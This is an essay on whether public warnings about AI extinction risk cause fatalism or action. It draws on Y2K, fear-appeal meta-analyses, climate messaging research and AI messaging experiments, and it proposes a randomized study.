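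Whether a public forecast can be accurate depends on how people react to it. Suppose governments ban superintelligence if the announced risk is 50% or more, which leaves a risk of 10%, and otherwise do nothing, which leaves a risk of 70%. Any announcement of 50% or more will be too high and any lower one too low, so no forecast can be accurate. Suppose instead that people give up if the announced risk is 50% or more, which makes the risk 90%, and otherwise work hard enough to keep it at 10%. Both 10% and 90% are accurate forecasts in this case. Merton's bank is in the same situation, because it is safe if depositors think it is safe and fails if they think it will fail. A forecaster who announced 90% would be right, but she would be partly to blame for the risk because her forecast led people to give up.

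Nobody knows which of these cases best fits AI. To find out, researchers would have to measure how people react to warnings.

### The year 2000 problem

When people heed a warning and prevent the disaster, the best evidence that the warning was needed never appears. To save memory, many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. Engineers warned that this might disrupt banks, power stations and air traffic. Companies and governments spent years repairing their software, at a worldwide cost commonly estimated at $300 billion or more. On 1 January 2000 very little went wrong. Some people concluded that the repairs had worked, and others that the warnings had been hype.

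Suppose an observer began by thinking it equally likely that the danger was genuine and that it was a false alarm. If it was genuine and everyone made repairs, there was perhaps a 95% chance of a quiet New Year. If it was a false alarm, a quiet New Year was certain. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{genuine}|\text{quiet}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 0.49$$

The observer should hardly change her mind, because both theories predicted a quiet night.

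She could learn much more from countries that made few repairs. If a genuine danger would have left such a country only a 20% chance of a quiet New Year, a quiet one should lower her confidence that the danger was genuine from 50% to 17%. Skeptics make this argument, often citing Italy and Russia, which prepared much less than the United States and had little trouble. Defenders of the repairs reply that such countries depended less on computers, used software that foreign suppliers had already fixed, and could repair the rest as it broke. If these advantages raised the chance of a quiet New Year to 70%, her confidence should fall only to 41%.

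A warning of human extinction can't be tested by comparing careful countries with careless ones, because people in both would die. If every country heeded a warning about superintelligence, decades could pass without a disaster, and critics could cite them as proof that the alarmists were wrong. They might then persuade people to lift the restrictions, so the warning's success could slowly weaken its effect.

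### What frightening messages do

Psychologists have studied frightening messages since the 1950s, mostly in health campaigns. A "fear appeal" describes a danger and says it will harm people who don't follow certain advice. One influential theory, the extended parallel process model, gives a reason to expect resignation in some listeners. As *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* (2026) explains it, frightened people will try to deal with the danger if they think they can do something effective. Otherwise they will try to deal with their fear, by avoiding the subject, playing down the danger or rejecting the message.

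A strong version of this idea predicts that a warning will backfire if it doesn't tell people that the remedy works or that they can carry it out. Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, tested this prediction by combining results from 248 samples totaling 27,372 people. Each study compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder one or none. On average, the frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behavior in the recommended direction (d = 0.29).

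Fear appeals work on average, but their effect is modest (d = 0.29). Here d is the difference between two groups' averages, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals vary. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the frightened group has about a 58% chance of scoring higher than a random person from the other group, compared with 50% if the appeals had no effect.

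Messages that told people what they could do had larger effects, but messages that left this out still helped. The team found no circumstances in which fear appeals did harm on average, though a minority of people may still have despaired. These results are evidence against the idea that frightening people without reassuring them makes them give up.

Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, compared two kinds of reassurance, statements that the recommended action works and statements that people are capable of carrying it out. For example, a message might say that condoms prevent HIV infection, or that asking for help will be easy. In 158 comparisons with 19,736 people, fear appeals had an effect of 0.35 if they said that the action works, and 0.18 if they said nothing about it. Telling people that they could do it made no clear difference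 (0.29 with the statement, 0.31 without).

Some of the messages cast doubt on the remedy, for instance by saying that people can catch HIV even with a condom. These are the closest thing in this research to a hopeless warning. They still had a positive effect of 0.23, which didn't differ reliably from the effect of messages that said nothing about the remedy. But this result comes from only 17 comparisons with 1,311 people, and telling people that a remedy sometimes fails is very different from telling them that none exists.

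The two analyses are not independent, because they share an author and Bigsby and Albarracín took most of their studies from the earlier one. They also found only one experiment that varied the two kinds of reassurance separately, so their comparison is mainly between studies, which may have differed in other ways too. About half of their samples consisted of people aged 18 to 22, and on average 74% of participants were women. Tannenbaum and colleagues found stronger effects in audiences with more women, so the average effects may be too high for the general public.

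Critics doubt that fear appeals do much outside such studies. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a long dispute in which opponents argue that they trigger defensive reactions and work only in very rare cases. It is also easier to change what people say than what they do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* (2024) reviewed 54 articles and found favorable effects on attitudes and intentions, but only one study measured behavior. In that study, a frightening flipchart about tetanus did not increase vaccinations compared with a version without the frightening material.

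These findings apply only partly to AI. A health message usually recommends something that the reader can do alone and that doctors know is effective. A person who gets vaccinated protects herself even if nobody else does. No reader can stop superintelligence alone, and nobody has shown that a treaty would work. Of the topics Bigsby and Albarracín compared, the environment and other social concerns are most like AI in this respect. Fear appeals about them had an average effect of 0.06, which is close to zero, though this average comes from just 11 comparisons.

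One result probably does carry over, because it concerns how people weigh advice in general. If people respond more to a warning when they believe the remedy works, someone who warns about superintelligence has a practical reason to explain how a ban could work, as well as how everyone might die. People would respond less to a warning that treats the ban as hopeless, even if it didn't make them despair.

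### Gloomy messages about the climate

Climate change is a closer parallel to AI than tetanus, because one person's efforts hardly affect it. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 59,440 people in 63 countries. Each participant got one of 11 messages or exercises, or read a passage of literature instead. One message described the consequences of climate change in a "doom and gloom" style. Participants then said how strongly they believed in climate change and supported policies against it, and whether they would share on social media a fact about cutting emissions.

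Finally, participants could do a tedious task to get trees planted. They searched pages of numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit, and the researchers paid for one tree per completed page, up to eight. This tested whether people would make an effort and not just say they cared.

The gloomy message increased willingness to share by 12.1%, more than any of the other ten. But it reduced the number of trees people planted, which took more work than sharing. It also reduced support for climate policies among people who already doubted climate change.

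The researchers suggest that a gloomy message may make planting a tree seem futile. The result fits this resignation hypothesis, but tree planting also fell after an appeal to work together and after participants wrote a letter to a child who would read it in the future. Neither of these seems likely to make people despair, so something else probably contributed too. The exercises that reduced tree planting were also the ones that took longest, and participants may have run out of time or patience. Some of the reductions remained when the researchers allowed for the time each exercise took. Helplessness is therefore still a possible explanation, but the researchers haven't shown that it was the cause.

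People were willing to share a tip that giving up meat and dairy for two meals a day could cut the emissions from a person's food by 60%. Someone who thought that nothing would help would have little reason to pass it on, so their willingness also counts against the idea that they simply despaired.

In a related experiment, the researchers asked academics and members of the public to predict some of these results for Americans. The academics were better than the public at predicting effects on beliefs and support for policies. Neither group accurately predicted the effects on tree planting or did better than simple rules, such as assuming that no message would have any effect. This should make people less confident in claiming that talk of doom obviously spurs people to act or paralyzes them.

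If gloomy messages mainly put off doubters, they may do more harm in the debate about AI than in the one about climate change, because a larger share of listeners are doubters. Participants' average belief in climate change was about 86 out of 100, so the people the gloomy message put off were a minority. Far fewer people are convinced that AI might cause human extinction. The greater harm for AI is a guess based on climate research, and direct evidence about AI should override it.

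### Experiments on AI warnings

The largest direct test concerns a different complaint, that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments from 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the style the same across topics.

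In the first experiment, five headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. In the third, which repeated the question, the rise was 0.25 points. The warnings did change people's views, but only slightly.

Warnings about extinction didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In Hoes and Gilardi's second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. In the third, with 4,800 people, those who had read about extinction rated it 0.11 points higher, which could easily have been chance. Every group in that experiment thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language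 Models* (2026), a review, accepts this as evidence against the idea that such warnings distract individuals from immediate harms, but notes that it doesn't settle whether talk of extinction diverts funding or regulators' attention.

Distraction is different from resignation. A person who has despaired of preventing extinction may still worry a great deal about deepfakes, and someone who thinks only about extinction may be working hard to prevent it. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants whether they would sign a petition for responsible AI development and whether they supported regulation, questions that bear much more directly on resignation. Their short article focuses on distraction and doesn't discuss the answers, but they have published their data, so other researchers could check whether headlines about extinction made people more or less willing to sign.

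*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to studying what makes people act. The aim was to find messages that would make people likely to do something, such as sign a petition or contact a representative. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans evaluated 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, they saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children, and messages about existential risk did worst.

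This is a reason for campaigners to talk about jobs, but it isn't evidence that warnings of extinction make people give up. The method ranks messages against each other, so one theme has to come last even if all six make people more willing to act. Each theme also had only three messages, so a single bad one could pull down its average. The researchers found that a message about an AI therapist had done this to the mental health theme. People may also be poor judges of what would get them to act. However, the team wants to mobilize the public against AI risks, including extinction, so it had no obvious motive to make warnings of extinction look ineffective.

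Part of Trippenbach and colleagues' explanation is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people defensive, so Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that most people will dismiss a message like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies". Tannenbaum and colleagues had tested three predictions that other researchers drew from the theory about when mentioning death should make a fear appeal more or less effective. They found support for none, although 89 of their 248 samples came from studies that mentioned death. Those studies mostly used messages about people's own health. Warnings about extinction might work differently, but the evidence gives little reason to assume so.

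The team's other explanations are that people find it hard to relate an AI takeover to anything in their own lives, and that they underestimate how quickly exponential growth adds up. Both would make a warning seem unreal rather than hopeless. Campaigners would need to make the danger more vivid to address these problems, but would need to talk about remedies if their listeners had despaired.

### Do people think that AI can be stopped?

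Resignation here means wanting somebody to stop or slow AI while believing that nobody can. To measure how common it is, a poll has to ask the same people about both. Suppose one poll finds that 70% of people want AI development to slow down, and another finds that 50% think a slowdown is possible. The share who want a slowdown but think it impossible could be anywhere from 20%, if everyone who thinks it possible also wants it, to 50%, if everyone who doesn't want it thinks it possible.

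The poll could ask whether the United States and China could keep superintelligence from being built if both wanted to. This wording is meant to keep people from answering with a guess about what governments will choose.

Trippenbach and colleagues draw on a June 2025 survey by the Seismic Foundation, where two of them work, of about 2,000 people in each of five countries. Respondents saw AI as something that happens to them. This may reflect resignation, but people can feel powerless themselves and still think that governments could act. The survey also doesn't show that warnings made anyone feel this way. People might equally have got the idea from companies that describe advanced AI as inevitable, or from watching earlier technologies arrive without being consulted.

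### An experiment that would test the charge

Neither Hoes and Gilardi nor Trippenbach and colleagues asked people whether they thought anyone could prevent extinction, so their results don't show whether listeners who hear a conditional warning infer that doom is inevitable. Linguists have shown that listeners routinely infer more than a speaker's words imply, but not that they make this particular inference.

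Researchers could test whether warnings about AI make people think doom is inevitable by randomly dividing them into four groups. The first would read "If anyone builds superintelligence with today's methods, everyone will die." The second would read the same sentence followed by "Governments can still stop people from building it." The third would read "AI will kill everyone", and the fourth would read about something else. Everyone would then be asked whether the writer thinks anyone can prevent AI from killing everyone, and whether they think so themselves. The two questions should be separate because a reader might decide that the writer is a fatalist and disagree with him. That misunderstanding would be unfair to the writer but would do little to make the reader give up.

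Afterwards, participants would get a chance to do something that takes effort, such as writing to their representative. The researchers should compare the first two groups, which differ only by chance and by the extra sentence. Simply comparing participants who inferred inevitability with those who didn't could mislead, because people who were already resigned may be quicker to hear a warning as hopeless.

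Suppose the extra sentence reduced the share of people who thought doom inevitable from 40% to 15%, and raised the share who wrote a letter from 6% to 8%. If it affected letter-writing only by changing that belief, then losing the belief made people more likely to write by

$$\frac{0.08 - 0.06}{0.40 - 0.15} = 8 \text{ percentage points}$$

The true effect might be smaller, because mentioning governments could also remind people that they can write to their representative. If the sentence changed people's beliefs but not their behavior, that would suggest that listeners do misunderstand conditional warnings, but with little harm.

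To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.1, the study would need about 1,570 people in each group, or roughly 6,300 in all. Hoes and Gilardi recruited more than that across their three experiments, so a study of this size is feasible.

It would still not show how much the letters matter. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that politicians respond to the public on issues that voters rank as important, and that officials and interest groups mostly decide the rest. In their surveys, voters rank AI low. While that is true, fatalism among officials and the heads of AI companies probably affects the risk more than fatalism among the public. An online panel would include hardly any officials or company heads, so researchers would have to study them separately.
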